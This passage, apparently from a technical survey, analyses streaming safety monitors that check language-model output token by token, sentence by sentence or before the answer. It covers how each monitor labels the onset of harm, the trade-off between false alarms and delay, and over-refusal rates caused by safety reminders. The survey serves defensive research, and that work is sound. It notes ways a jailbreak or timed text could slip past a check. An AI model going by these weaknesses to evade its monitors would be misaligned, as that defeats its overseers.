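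A language model then split each answer into sentences and labelled each one harmful or harmless. Li and colleagues kept a harmful answer only if it had at least one harmful sentence, and a harmless answer only if all its sentences were harmless. Within harmful sentences, they labelled nouns, verbs and adjectives harmful and words such as "the" and "of" harmless. In harmful answers to harmful prompts, 46% of the sentences and 33% of the words were labelled harmful.

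In an example from the labelling model's instructions, a sentence that only announces harmful steps counts as harmful. By that standard, the chatbot's first sentence after the warning would probably count too, and the onset would be its first verb, "asked", at token 45. "However" would still count as harmless because it isn't a noun, verb or adjective.

Li and colleagues had tried two other ways to label words. One compared a safety-trained model with an unrestricted one and marked the words whose probabilities differed most. The other asked GPT-4o-mini to delete words until the answer was harmless, and marked the deleted words. They inspected the labels by hand and found neither method reliable. In a trial with the 1.5B version of the monitor, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers was 89.9 with the first method's labels, 92.8 with the second's and 97.9 with those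 from the word-class rule. The trial scored only the verdict on the whole answer, so it doesn't show which labels find the onset of harm most accurately.

The filtering also made the task easier. The number of harmless answers fell from 29,564 to 16,245, apparently because the labelling model had flagged at least one sentence in each of the others. Answers like these cause false alarms, and the test set comes from the same filtered data.

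#### Learning from tokens and whole answers together

The monitor is a Qwen2.5 model of 0.5, 1.5 or 7 billion parameters with two small classifiers on top. The token scorer rates each token from its hidden state. The holistic scorer rates the whole answer from the hidden state of the last token, and Li and colleagues remove it after training. Training both together is meant to give the hidden states some information about where an answer is heading. The training loss is

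L = α · L_token + (1 − α) · L_whole + β · L_logic.

The first two terms penalise errors on the token labels and on the label of the whole answer. The third penalises contradictions between the two scorers:

L_logic = −log(1 − w + w · m),

where w is the score for the whole answer and m is the highest score of any token. If w is 0.9 and m is only 0.1, the penalty is 1.66, because a harmful answer should contain at least one harmful token. If m rises to 0.9, the penalty drops to 0.09. When w is low, the penalty is close to zero whatever the tokens score, so this term does little to prevent false alarms. The results for the 7B version fit this. With the term, it caught 97.2% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless ones. Without it, it caught 92.4% and wrongly flagged 0.7%.

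The Streaming Content Monitor roughly matches classifiers that read the finished answer. The 1.5B version had an average F1 of 97.9, compared with 98.2 for a full-answer classifier of the same size. The 7B version beat the 7B full-answer classifier by almost five points, but that classifier also did much worse than the 1.5B full-answer classifier, so its training probably went badly.

On average, the monitor raised the alarm after processing 18% of a harmful answer. It caught about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of their tokens and more than 80% within the first 30%. Harmful answers in FineHarm average about 416 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words. Li and colleagues don't compare the alarm with the labelled onset of harm, so these figures don't measure detection delay. An alarm after 75 words is late if the answer was harmful from its first sentence, but very early if it turned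 harmful halfway through.

Some of the early alarms may come from turning points like the one in the cinema example. Li and colleagues describe an answer that calls poaching illegal and harmful to local communities, then continues with "However" and offers a guide for people determined to do it. They report that the monitor detects this "However". It can't have learned this directly from the token labels, since the word-class rule treats the word as harmless, so it must have learned it from the surrounding text or from the labels for whole answers.

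An operator can run the monitor alongside the protected model. In Li and colleagues' timing tests, checking a token took slightly less time than generating one with a model of the same size. The application can therefore check each token before the user gets it while holding back only one token, but the operator has to pay for a second model.

#### Waiting for k flagged tokens

The monitor doesn't have to stop at the first token it flags. Under the delay-k rule, the alarm comes at the first step t where

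(number of tokens up to t with a score of at least θ) ≥ k.

The name is a little misleading, because k counts only the flagged tokens, not every token generated. The flagged tokens needn't be consecutive, and the count never resets.

Suppose the monitor flags every noun, verb and adjective after "However" in the cinema example, except "is", which it treats as a function word. The flagged words are "asked", "film", "ends", "captain", "opens", "letter", "learns", "brother", "sank" and "ship". The monitor stops the answer at token 45 if k = 1, token 55 if k = 4, and token 66 if k = 10. The two monitors in the table of delays could therefore be the same monitor with different values of k.

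As k increased from 1, precision, the share of alarms that were correct, rose from about 0.84 to 0.98. Recall, the share of harmful answers caught, fell from about 0.99 to 0.91, because some harmful answers had too few flagged tokens. The main tests used k = 4.

Precision depends on how common harmful answers are, and they make up 44% of FineHarm. At that share, the figures imply that the monitor falsely flagged about 15% of harmless answers with k = 1 and 1.5% with the largest k. If only one answer in a hundred were harmful, its precision would be about 6% with k = 1 and 39% with the largest k. The share is probably even lower for an ordinary chatbot, so with k = 1 the monitor would mostly interrupt innocent users.

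Li and colleagues suggest a small k for children's services, where missing a harmful answer is worse, and a larger k for customer service. The right k also depends on answer length, because a long harmless answer has more chances than a short one to collect k false flags.

### Qwen3Guard-Stream: labels from sampled continuations

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) from the Qwen team describes a different way to find where harm begins. The team trained a generative guard, which reads a finished answer and writes a verdict, and Qwen3Guard-Stream, which labels every token as safe, controversial or unsafe. "Controversial" covers content that only some policies would allow.

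To train the streaming version, the team took answers already labelled unsafe or controversial and made a prefix ending at each token. Several language models then continued each prefix, and the generative guard judged the completed answers. A prefix passed this test if at least 85% of its continuations were unsafe or controversial, a threshold that had agreed well with human labels in pilot experiments.

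This test can put the onset too early, because a model answering a harmful request may go on to write harmful text even if the prefix is harmless. The team therefore had a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, judge each prefix on its own, with instructions not to guess what would come next. The onset is the first token at which the prefix is unsafe by both tests. Tokens before the onset are labeled safe, and the rest get the label of the whole answer.

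In the cinema example, nearly every continuation would reveal the ending once the chatbot has written "here is how the film ends". The second test probably wouldn't be met until "sank", so the label would go there, 19 tokens later than in FineHarm. The sampled continuations are only an extra condition that can delay the onset but can't move it to a point where the text still looks harmless, so Qwen3Guard-Stream learns mainly to recognise harm rather than forecast it.

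Qwen3Guard-Stream has two sets of classifiers on the last layer of a Qwen3 model, one for the prompt and one for the answer. The loss for the answer is averaged over all its tokens. The guard raises an alarm only after two flagged tokens in a row, so that a single odd token can't trigger it. On English benchmarks for answers, the 8B version had an average F1 of 81.1, compared with 83.9 for the generative guard, so judging unfinished text lowered its score by about three points.

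#### What happens when annotators disagree

To test whether the guard finds where harm begins, the team asked annotators to mark the first unsafe or controversial sentence in each answer, because people often disagree about the exact token. The team then removed the answers on which annotators still disagreed, leaving 813 ordinary answers and 569 that also include the model's reasoning.

In nearly 86% of the ordinary answers, the guard's first flagged token was inside the marked sentence. With reasoning included, it detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases. Reasoning is harder to monitor because it is informal and loosely structured.

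The 86% applies to answers whose onset was clear enough for annotators to agree on. Because the other answers were removed, it doesn't measure how a guard handles ambiguous onsets, and the rate on those could be much lower. Annotators would split on an answer like the chatbot's, in which one sentence announces the harm and the next delivers it. If they all chose the announcement, an alarm at token 45 would be a hit and one at token 66 a miss. The reverse would be true if they all chose the next sentence.

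Kavumba and colleagues apparently used the same 813 answers to compare forecasting with recognition. The small advantage they found for forecasting therefore also comes only from answers with an agreed onset of harm, although forecasting should help most where the text turns harmful gradually.

### ADTGuard: refining the labels during training

*NExT-Guard* (2026) is a monitor that needs neither token labels nor training, but it raised many false alarms in the comparison with PGuard. ADTGuard (October 2026) starts with labels for whole answers and uses its own risk scores to infer token labels.

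In the first of five passes through the training data, every token of a harmful answer has a target of 1. After each pass, the training program looks at where the risk score rose within each harmful answer. It ignores the falls, divides each rise by the total, and adds the shares up from left to right. The result is a curve cₜ that climbs from near 0 to 1. The target for token t in the next pass is

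qₜ = β + (1 − β) · cₜ,

with β set to 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0 and 0 over the five passes. Targets for harmless answers are always 0.

Suppose the scores at five points in a harmful answer are 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. The rises are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, so the curve is 0, 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1. With β at 0.5, the targets are 0.5, 0.5, 0.63, 0.88 and 1. With β at 0, the targets equal the curve, so the opening counts as completely safe. In one published example, the average target over the first quarter of a harmful answer fell from 1 to 0.06 by the last pass.

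The method probably works because harmless openings appear in both kinds of answer. A classifier trained to score the same warning 1 in one answer and 0 in another will give it an intermediate score, and the score will rise only once the text becomes typical of harmful answers. However, nothing outside the model corrects the result. If harmful answers in the training data often open with warnings, the score may rise at the warning, and the next pass will reinforce that mistake. A harmful prompt could cause a similar error by raising the score from the first token. *ADTGuard* acknowledges that its data contain no independently marked onsets, so the refined targets don't establish where harm begins.

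#### Choosing layers and accumulating risk

ADTGuard reads the hidden states of the protected model, which stays unchanged. For each new token, a small network called the router uses the prompt and the prefix to pick four layers to read. In one training run on Qwen3-8B, layers 20 to 22 accounted for 73% of the choices. The exact set of four layers changed from one token to the next 41% of the time in unsafe answers and 51% of the time in safe ones.

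A second component combines the four readings from the lowest layer to the highest. A third keeps a running state that starts from the prompt and updates with every token:

new state = A · old state + B · new reading.

A and B depend on the current token. The combined evidence from the layers adjusts how much the state changes, so the monitor can keep earlier evidence through uninformative words and react quickly to a revealing one. Training also penalises any fall in the risk score, on the reasoning that an answer doesn't become safe again after its harmful part.

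ADTGuard measures its accuracy mainly with streaming F1, which counts an answer as flagged if the score passes 0.5 at any token. The table shows how streaming F1 changed on one benchmark as the developers added each part to a simple classifier.

| Version | F1 at the last token | Streaming F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier | 87.3 | 86.1 |
| + choice of layers | 88.1 | 86.1 |
| + accumulation across layers and tokens | 92.8 | 87.5 |
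| + refined targets | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| + penalty for falling scores | 93.7 | 93.6 |

Refining the token labels raised streaming F1 by about six points, while adding prefix-based layer selection barely changed it. The full system scored 93.6 with four layers and 91.9 with one, but it wasn't compared with a version that always reads the same four layers. These results therefore strongly support better token labels but provide little evidence for adaptive layer selection.

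The refined targets mostly reduced false alarms, from 29% of harmless answers to 8%, but the share of harmful answers missed rose from 2% to 6%. Delay-k makes the same kind of trade-off by waiting for more flagged tokens, rather than in training as ADTGuard does.

ADTGuard had a higher streaming F1 than Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B on four of five benchmarks. It led by 5.1 points on one and by less than a point on the other three, and trailed by 4.4 points on the fifth. Before the comparison, ADTGuard's developers adapted Qwen3Guard-Stream to each benchmark using only the label at the end of each answer. This could have weakened the token-by-token judgement that the Qwen team had trained into it, so the small leads are weak evidence that ADTGuard is better.

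The extra module has about 16 million trainable parameters. On Qwen3-8B, checking each token added 2.33 milliseconds, which raised the time to write 1,024 tokens after a 1,000-token prompt by 12%, from 19.3 to 21.7 seconds. The application releases each token only after checking it, so the user never receives a token that fails the check.

Even so, ADTGuard can flag harm late. In a published case, a user asks for euphemistic ridicule of someone's weight, and ADTGuard stops the answer at token 105 of 236, after four of the taunts have reached the user. Streaming F1 scores this as a complete success, and would give the same score if ADTGuard had flagged the answer only at the last token.

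### FreoStream: training a second opinion

FreoStream, from June 2026, adds a second check that judges each alarm against the likely continuation. To train this step, the developers cut answers from BeaverTails, a public AI safety dataset, at random points. GPT-4o read each prefix, wrote a short summary of what might follow, and explained whether the answer was safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared the summary with the text that followed, and the developers discarded examples where the two didn't match or the reasoning contradicted the known label. They used the remaining examples to train an add-on for the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream model, which has 0.6 billion parameters.

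A sensitive guard might raise an alarm at the word "However" in the cinema example. The second judgement confirms the alarm if the predicted summary describes the ending, but the answer continues if the summary describes a polite suggestion to watch the film. Choosing correctly between tokens 41 and 64 then matters less, because an alarm at the earliest defensible onset no longer has to end the answer.

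The large reduction in over-refusal with GPT-4o was partly reproduced with DeepSeek-R1 as the protected model, where *FreoStream* reports a fall from 20.9% to 9.4%. The average ASR went from 6.5% to 6.4%. The second judgement can only cancel alarms, so it can't by itself stop more attacks, and this small drop must be chance variation in the test.

The improvement against jailbreaks comes from separate training of the token-level guard. With GPT-4o, this lowered the average ASR from 17.1% to 12.5% and left over-refusal almost unchanged. The developers wanted the guard to learn from the reasoning examples without picking up anything irrelevant to safety. They calculated two gradients, which give the direction in which training should change the model's weights: g_r from the reasoning examples and g_s from examples with token labels. With their settings, the guard then learns from

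g = g_s + (⟨g_r, g_s⟩ / ‖g_s‖²) · g_s,

where ⟨g_r, g_s⟩ measures how far the two gradients agree. Both terms are multiples of g_s. As the formula stands, the reasoning examples can change the size of each step but not its direction, so the guard learns almost entirely from the token labels. Those labels came from Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B, which means that FreoStream's idea of where harm begins is largely the one that the Qwen team built into its own guard.

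## Where to place the checks: tokens, sentences, claims and reasoning

Even an accurate guard can flag harmful text only when it runs. Checking every token gives the shortest delay, but it needs the most computation and makes the guard classify unfinished phrases. A guard that runs less often can check whole sentences or claims, but the model may write a lot of unsafe text between checks.

### Exposure between checks

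Suppose a guard runs after every N tokens, the user sees each token immediately, and harm is equally likely to begin at any of the N tokens between two checks. If it begins right after a check, the model writes N unsafe tokens before the next one. If it begins at the last token before a check, the model writes only one. The average is (N + 1)/2, or about N/2. The model also keeps writing while the guard reads, so the average exposure is

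(N + 1)/2 + v · c,

where v is the writing speed in tokens per second and c is the duration of a check in seconds.

The first term is 13 tokens with a check every 25 tokens, as in Any-Depth Alignment, and 50.5 with a check every 100. At 40 tokens per second, a check that takes 25 milliseconds adds one token, for totals of 14 and 51.5. A guard that takes half a second adds 20 tokens, for totals of 33 and 70.5. With the slow guard and a check every 25 tokens, more than half of the exposure comes from the guard's running time, so a faster guard would help more than extra checks.

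These figures hold only if the first check after the onset catches the harm. If each check instead catches it with probability q, independently of the others, the average rises by N(1 − q)/q tokens. For q = 0.8, that is about 6 tokens at N = 25 and 25 tokens at N = 100. The real increase is probably larger, because a guard that misses a passage once is likely to miss it again a few tokens later.

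The table compares several schedules, leaving out the running time and assuming again that the first check succeeds.

| Schedule | Checks per 100 tokens | Average unsafe tokens before a check |
|---|---|---|
| Every token | 100 | 1 |
| Every 25 tokens | 4 | 13 |
| Every 100 tokens | 1 | 50.5 |
| A random 20% of steps | 20 | 5 |
| A random 5% of steps | 5 | 20 |
| End of every ten-token sentence | 10 | 5.5, or 10 if harm starts with the sentence |

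SafeProbing checks at random steps, which is less efficient than checking at fixed intervals. Checking every 5 tokens gives an average exposure of 3 tokens, compared with 5 for the same number of random checks. Checking every 20 tokens gives 10.5, compared with 20. The difference arises because random checks leave some long gaps, and harm is more likely to begin in a long gap than in a short one. However, an attacker can't predict random checks, so can't plan to make the text look harmless at each one. This matters more for a monitor that responds mainly to the latest words than for a guard that rereads the whole prefix.

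### Holding text back until it passes

An application can avoid most of this exposure by hiding each block of text until the guard has passed it. The user then waits N/v + c seconds for the first block. At 40 tokens per second with a 25-millisecond check, that is 0.65 seconds for a 25-token block, or 2.5 seconds for a 100-token block. After that, the model writes the next block while the user reads the previous one, so the text can appear at its normal speed, delayed by one block.

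Holding back each block until the guard has checked it removes the exposure caused by the checking schedule, so the user sees none of the harm that the guard catches in the block where it begins. If the guard recognises the harm only in the next block, the user has already read the unsafe part of the earlier one, which averages (N + 1)/2 tokens for blocks of N tokens. Holding back two blocks would cover that case but double the initial wait.

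### Sentence by sentence: SentGuard

SentGuard, the system built by Yu and colleagues, uses the sentence as its block. With τ₀ = 0 and T as the last token of the answer, the i-th check comes at

τᵢ = min { t > τᵢ₋₁ : a sentence ends at t, or t = T }.

Each τᵢ is a stopping time, and the guard blocks the text if the risk score at τᵢ reaches a threshold. While the guard reads the text up to the end of one sentence, the model writes the next sentence into a hidden buffer. In the cinema example, the guard would read the first revealing sentence while the chatbot wrote the second, and the user would see neither.

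To train the guard, Yu and colleagues built StreamSafe, a dataset of 62,000 full and partial conversations. They cut the answers at sentence ends, taking prefixes of many lengths from safe answers and sampling unsafe answers more heavily around the first unsafe sentence, where the guard most needs training. Each prefix is labeled safe, uncertain or unsafe, and the operator can decide whether "uncertain" should stop the answer or let it continue under monitoring. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on full conversations first, then on full and partial ones together, weighting the partial ones four times as heavily.

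The table averages the results over five benchmarks. It counts a safe answer as wrongly flagged if the guard flags it at any sentence.

| Guard | Unsafe answers caught within two sentences | Safe answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 90.5% | 7.4% |
| WildGuard-7B | 80.1% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen | 77.9% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream | 69.6% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.3% | 17.8% |

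On finished answers, the best guards score almost the same, with an average F1 of 88.7 for SentGuard, 88.5 for Qwen3Guard-8B and 88.3 for WildGuard. SentGuard's advantage is therefore in judging unfinished text, and much of it comes from training on prefixes. Without prefix training, the share of unsafe answers caught within two sentences fell from 88.7% to 61.3% on one benchmark and from 89.8% to 66.9% on StreamSafe. That comparison leaves out false alarms, so part of the gain could come from the guard flagging text more readily. Model size made little difference, with versions from 3 to 30 billion parameters all catching between 89.5% and 89.8% on StreamSafe.

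Yu and colleagues didn't run the same guard on other schedules, so their results don't establish that sentence ends are the best places to check. They also count sentences from the start of the answer rather than from where the harm begins. On StreamSafe, SentGuard caught 54.6% of unsafe answers at the first sentence and another 35.2% at the second. For the answers caught at the second sentence, the buffer would already have released the first, which may or may not have been unsafe.

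The parallel checks add very little time. Yu and colleagues replayed their test answers as simulated streams. The answers averaged 160 tokens in 16 sentences, and each check took an average of 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model for every check would add 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. Running the checks while the model writes adds only the 36 milliseconds for the last check, as long as a sentence takes longer to write than to check. This holds up to at least 160 tokens per second, where an average sentence of ten tokens takes 62.5 milliseconds to write. At 320 tokens per second, the guard falls slightly behind and the added time grows to 102.5 milliseconds.

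Those figures measure the delay in finishing the answer. The delay before the first words appear can be longer. At 20 tokens per second, the user waits about 536 milliseconds for the first sentence to be written and checked, compared with 50 milliseconds for a single unchecked token. But stopping early saves work. SentGuard needed 5% to 27% of an unsafe answer to reach its decision, depending on the benchmark, and saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens.

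### Claim by claim: C-SafeGen

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) places its checks at the ends of claims, which are stretches of text that express a complete thought. It finds these points with little computation by using the protected model's own probabilities. A claim ends when the model gives a full stop, a newline or a similar token a probability above a threshold α_t, and more than α_l tokens have passed since the last claim ended. In practice, a claim is close to a sentence with a minimum length, and the check can run just before the full stop appears.

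At each claim point, a guard model scores the text. The program deletes the latest claim and samples a new one if

(lowest score of an acceptable category) − (highest score of an unacceptable one) ≤ α_b.

If the guard has only two categories and gives "safe" a probability s, this rule deletes the claim when s ≤ (1 + α_b)/2. With α_b = 0.6, a claim is kept only if s is above 0.8. Kang and colleagues call the rule's output a backtrack probability, but it is always 0 or 1, so only the resampling is random. As written, the formula would reject every claim at α_b = 1. At α_b = 0, it would still delete claims that the guard rates as more likely unsafe than safe, although Kang and colleagues describe that setting as ordinary greedy decoding.

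If the program keeps getting stuck, it alters the model's stored calculations for the earlier text, for instance with random noise, so that the next attempt comes out differently. The application must also buffer the output so that users don't see claims appear and then vanish.

#### What the certificate covers

C-SafeGen comes with a statistical certificate. The operator runs the system on n test prompts and averages the guard's unsafe probability over the answers, which gives R̂. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average risk on new prompts from the same source is at most b, where b is the number above R̂ that satisfies

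n · h(R̂, b) = ln(1/δ), with h(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

Kang and colleagues also calculate a bound from the binomial distribution and use the smaller of the two. If the average risk is 5% on 500 test prompts and δ is 5%, the formula above gives a bound of about 7.8%. With 50 prompts, it gives about 16%. An operator can also set a target risk, test several settings and keep those that meet the target, correcting for the number of settings tested. In an experiment with a target of 10%, the measured risk stayed below 10% for every setting.

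The proof behind the certificate bounds only the average risk, although the theorem is worded as a bound on the risk of a single answer. "Risk" here means the guard's own estimate, which leaves out any harm the guard fails to detect. The new prompts must also resemble the test prompts, whereas attackers look for prompts that the operator hasn't tried. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends on the guard and on the source of the prompts.

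In tests on two Llama-3.1 models under GCG attacks, C-SafeGen had the lowest risk of six methods, including SafeDecoding. However, the guard that filters the claims also defines the risk, which favours C-SafeGen over methods that don't use that guard. C-SafeGen took about 7 seconds per prompt, or less than 5 when it reused stored calculations for claims that had already passed. Generating ten complete answers and choosing the safest took over 40 seconds.

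#### A theorem that doesn't hold

Kang and colleagues also state that backtracking, without the added noise, leaves the model's output distribution unchanged apart from removing the answers the guard rejects. They assume that at least one acceptable answer exists and that an answer with an unsafe prefix is unsafe as a whole, but the result doesn't follow from these assumptions.

Suppose the cinema chatbot opens half of its answers with the plot and half with the cast. After a plot opening, 90% of continuations give away the ending, and after a cast opening none do. If every answer that reveals the ending were discarded, 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50), or 9%, of the remaining answers would open with the plot. C-SafeGen deletes only the latest claim, so it would keep the plot opening and resample what follows, and half of its answers would still open with the plot. All of its answers would pass the guard,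 but after a plot opening it would need an average of ten attempts to find a continuation that passes.

The assumption about unsafe prefixes is also doubtful, because later text can change the meaning of earlier text. For example, an answer may quote a dangerous claim to correct it. Such reversals are common in models that reason before they answer.

### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes a long passage of reasoning, set off by special markers, before its answer. If the application hides the reasoning, the guard can read hundreds of tokens before the answer starts without making the user wait longer. If the application shows the reasoning, that text needs the same protection as the answer. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) tells developers not to show raw reasoning to users without filtering, moderation or summarisation, since it can contain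 language that doesn't meet OpenAI's usual safety policies.

A model's reasoning can be unsafe when its answer is safe, and the reverse also happens. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) had 15 models respond to about 41,000 prompts each, and scored the reasoning and the answers separately on 20 safety principles, from 1 (no concern) to 5 (severe). They call a response a leak if the reasoning scores at least 4 on some principle but the answer doesn't, and an escape if the answer does but the reasoning doesn't. The reasoning scored worse on average in all 15 models, though the largest gap was only 0.03 points because most outputs were harmless. Because escapes occur, checking the reasoning can't replace checking the answer.

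#### When reasoning mentions harm in order to avoid it

A leak in hidden reasoning doesn't harm the user, and a guard that stops there and shows a refusal changes little, because the model was often about to refuse anyway. Stopping there is a more serious mistake when the request is harmless. For example, the cinema chatbot may have to recall a film's ending in its reasoning to write a review that doesn't reveal it. A guard that stops at the first mention of the ending would block that review.

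*SFCoT* (2026) runs this risk. It rates each reasoning step on its wording, meaning and fit with policy, and cuts the reasoning off as soon as it rates a step clearly unsafe. But the role of a step often depends on what follows. In *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a sentence calling an activity illegal may lead to a refusal or serve as a disclaimer before harmful instructions. They labelled 56,931 sentences from 1,018 reasoning passages with 16 such roles. Simple probes on hidden states scored above 0.85 (F1 averaged over classes) at separating harmful from safe sentences, but between 0.46 and 0.50 at distinguishing all 16 roles.

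Kakkar and colleagues found that about 70% of the passages that reached harmful planning or instructions had neither a safety remark nor an excuse for complying in the five sentences before that point. A monitor that waits for such signs would therefore miss most transitions to harmful content. The researchers used only passages that an earlier project, *ReasoningShield* (2025), had rated harmful or partly harmful, so they couldn't measure how often a monitor would interrupt harmless reasoning.

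#### Predicting the answer from part of the reasoning

A monitor can predict whether the answer will be harmful, instead of judging whether the reasoning is. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave harmful requests to models that had lost much of their safety training while learning to reason from maths and science examples. They cut the reasoning after each sentence, generated an answer from each cut, and trained a probe on the hidden state at the cut to predict whether that answer would be safe.

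For one seven-billion-parameter model, the probe scored an F1 of 69.1 at identifying safe answers. GPT-4.1-nano, which read the text of the reasoning, scored 52.1, a classifier that looked for harmful content scored 51.8, and random guessing scored 27.0. Harmful reasoning often led to a safe answer and vice versa. The probe improved steadily as it read more of the reasoning, from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. Chan and colleagues conclude that reliable prediction requires about half of the reasoning.

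In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found a much earlier signal in four other models. A probe on the hidden state of the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would refuse or comply, with an AUC between 0.84 and 0.95. The token's text was almost useless for this prediction. The difference from Chan and colleagues' results is probably due partly to the models and partly to the metrics, since a high AUC can occur with a modest F1 when one outcome is rare.

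Ri and colleagues also tested how early in the reasoning the outcome is settled. They cut each reasoning passage at several points and sampled eight answers from each cut. They measured disagreement among the answers as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals, which gives 1 for an even split and 0 when all eight agree. The average was already below 0.2 after 20% of the reasoning, roughly the value for a 95-to-5 split. Between 71% and 92% of the switches in the text between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance had no significant effect on the answer.

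If the decision comes this early, later safety reminders should have little effect. The table gives Ri and colleagues' results for three defences that insert such reminders at different times. Each cell shows the ASR on difficult harmful prompts, followed by the over-refusal rate on harmless ones. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens.

| Reminder inserted | Qwen3-8B | Olmo-3-7B-Think | Phi-4-Reasoning |
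|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 86.9% / 6.0% | 70.6% / 21.2% | 47.3% / 38.5% |
| At the start (SafePath) | 68.2% / 13.5% | 30.7% / 49.1% | 31.9% / 71.9% |
| At regular intervals (PSR) | 86.9% / 6.1% | 38.0% / 43.5% | 32.7% / 70.6% |
| At points chosen by entropy (SafeRemind) | 80.8% / 11.0% | 32.5% / 44.9% | 33.3% / 70.4% |

On Olmo and Phi, all three schedules reduced successful attacks but increased refusals of harmless requests, with much the same tradeoff between the two. The reminders also differed in wording, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, but it gives no evidence that a better schedule avoids the tradeoff.

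#### The middle of the reasoning can mislead

Even if a model decides early whether to comply, some later points may be better for a check than others. Ri and colleagues compared the hidden states of reasoning that ended in refusal with those of reasoning that ended in compliance. They found that the two groups were far apart at the first token, closer together through the middle, and far apart again at the end.

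Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, offer a possible explanation. They trained a probe to recognise states that come before a refusal, and tracked its score as models reasoned about harmful prompts. In models with weak safety training, the score climbed and stayed about as high as in well-trained models, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, the fixed markers that close the reasoning, and the models went on to comply. Well-trained models showed little or no drop. So midway through the reasoning, a model that will refuse and one that will comply can have similar scores. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) likewise reports that refusal is less cleanly localised in reasoning models than in chat models.

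A high refusal score halfway through is good evidence that the request is harmful but poor evidence that the model will refuse it. A low score at the end could mean either that the request is harmless or that it is harmful and the model is about to answer it. A monitor could tell these cases apart by comparing the two scores, because only the second should show a large drop. Yin and colleagues use the size of the drop to choose training examples, but they don't test it as a trigger for intervening.

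When reasoning is hidden, the main check therefore probably works best just before the answer, when the evidence is strongest and the user has seen nothing. Checking earlier mainly saves computation.

#### A learned check before the answer: Safe Trigger

Miao, Li and colleagues (2026) train the model to run this check itself in *Adaptive and Explicit &lt;safe&gt;*. They had noticed that models can often recognise their own failures afterwards. They asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B to review harmful requests it had answered, along with its reasoning for each. It identified the risk in 82% of cases from a set of plainly harmful requests and 45% from a set of jailbreaks.

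The Safe Trigger method adds a short safety analysis between the reasoning and the answer. The model examines the request, checks whether its reasoning took the risk into account, and writes guidance for the answer. The training set has 30,000 requests, split equally among ordinary requests, harmful requests and jailbreaks. Only the examples for harmful requests and jailbreaks include the analysis, so the model learns when to write it as well as what to write. Further training on 20,000 jailbreaks rewards safe answers above all, and rewards them more when the model also writes the analysis.

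The trained model wrote the analysis for nearly all harmful requests and almost never for ordinary ones. It sometimes did so for harmless requests that sound dangerous, but then usually went on to answer them. As in FreoStream, starting the second check doesn't commit the system to a refusal. The weakness is that the model under attack also triggers the check, so a jailbreak that stops it from starting the analysis would disable the check.

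The table shows averages over four models and compares Safe Trigger with a version of SafePath that trains the model to write a safety phrase at the start of its reasoning.

| Method | ASR, harmful requests | ASR, jailbreaks | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 16.2% | 27.2% | 3.5% |
| SafePath, start of reasoning | 10.7% | 20.0% | 7.0% |
| Safe Trigger, end of reasoning | 3.6% | 7.8% | 3.6% |

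The later check did better on average, but the methods also differ in their training data. Safe Trigger was trained on jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, which is also the source of one of the tests. Even on that test, SafePath did slightly better on two of the four models, including Qwen3-32B, where the ASR was 24.8% with SafePath and 27.1% with Safe Trigger.

Safe Trigger's low over-refusal rate may also be due as much to an easy test as to the timing of its check. Miao and colleagues measured over-refusal on the harmless part of XSTest, where another training method, STAR-1, lowered the rate on Qwen3-8B from 3.2% to 2.4%. Ri and colleagues tested STAR-1 on the same model with 2,885 harmless prompts and found that it raised over-refusal from 6.0% to 45.5%. They didn't test Safe Trigger.

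## Turning risk scores into an alarm

False alarms add up over the checks in an answer. If n independent checks on a harmless answer each misfire with probability p, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each check has a p = 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a guard that checks all 500 tokens of a harmless answer stops it 39% of the time. A guard that checks every 20 tokens makes only 25 checks and stops it 2.5% of the time. Reducing the token-by-token guard's false-alarm rate to 1% per answer would require a threshold so high that only one check in 50,000 raises a false alarm, and the guard would then miss a lot of harm.

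### When scores depend on each other

Neighbouring scores aren't independent, so the false alarm rate depends on how misfires cluster. With a 0.1% misfire rate per score, a guard that stops an answer at the first misfire would stop 0.1% of harmless 500-score answers if all the scores in each answer were identical. It would stop 50%, the highest rate possible, if no answer contained more than one misfire.

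Neighbouring tokens can have very similar scores. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, which studied invented facts rather than jailbreaks, measured a correlation of 0.94 between neighbouring scores in text without errors.

A common remedy is to wait for several high scores. Qwen3Guard-Stream needs two flagged tokens in a row, TrajGuard needs three, and the delay-k rule needs k anywhere in the answer. These rules are much less useful than they look when high scores cluster. In the table, 1% of token scores in harmless answers are high. The middle column assumes the scores are independent, and the right-hand column assumes a high score is followed by another 90% of the time.

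| Alarm after | Harmless 500-token answers stopped, independent scores | Same, clustered scores |
|---|---|---|
| One high score | 99% | 40% |
| Two in a row | 5% | 37% |
| Three in a row | 0.05% | 34% |

Waiting for three high scores in a row nearly eliminates false alarms when the scores are independent, but it hardly helps when they are clustered, because a guard that scores one token wrongly usually scores the next few wrongly too.

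### One very high score or two fairly high ones

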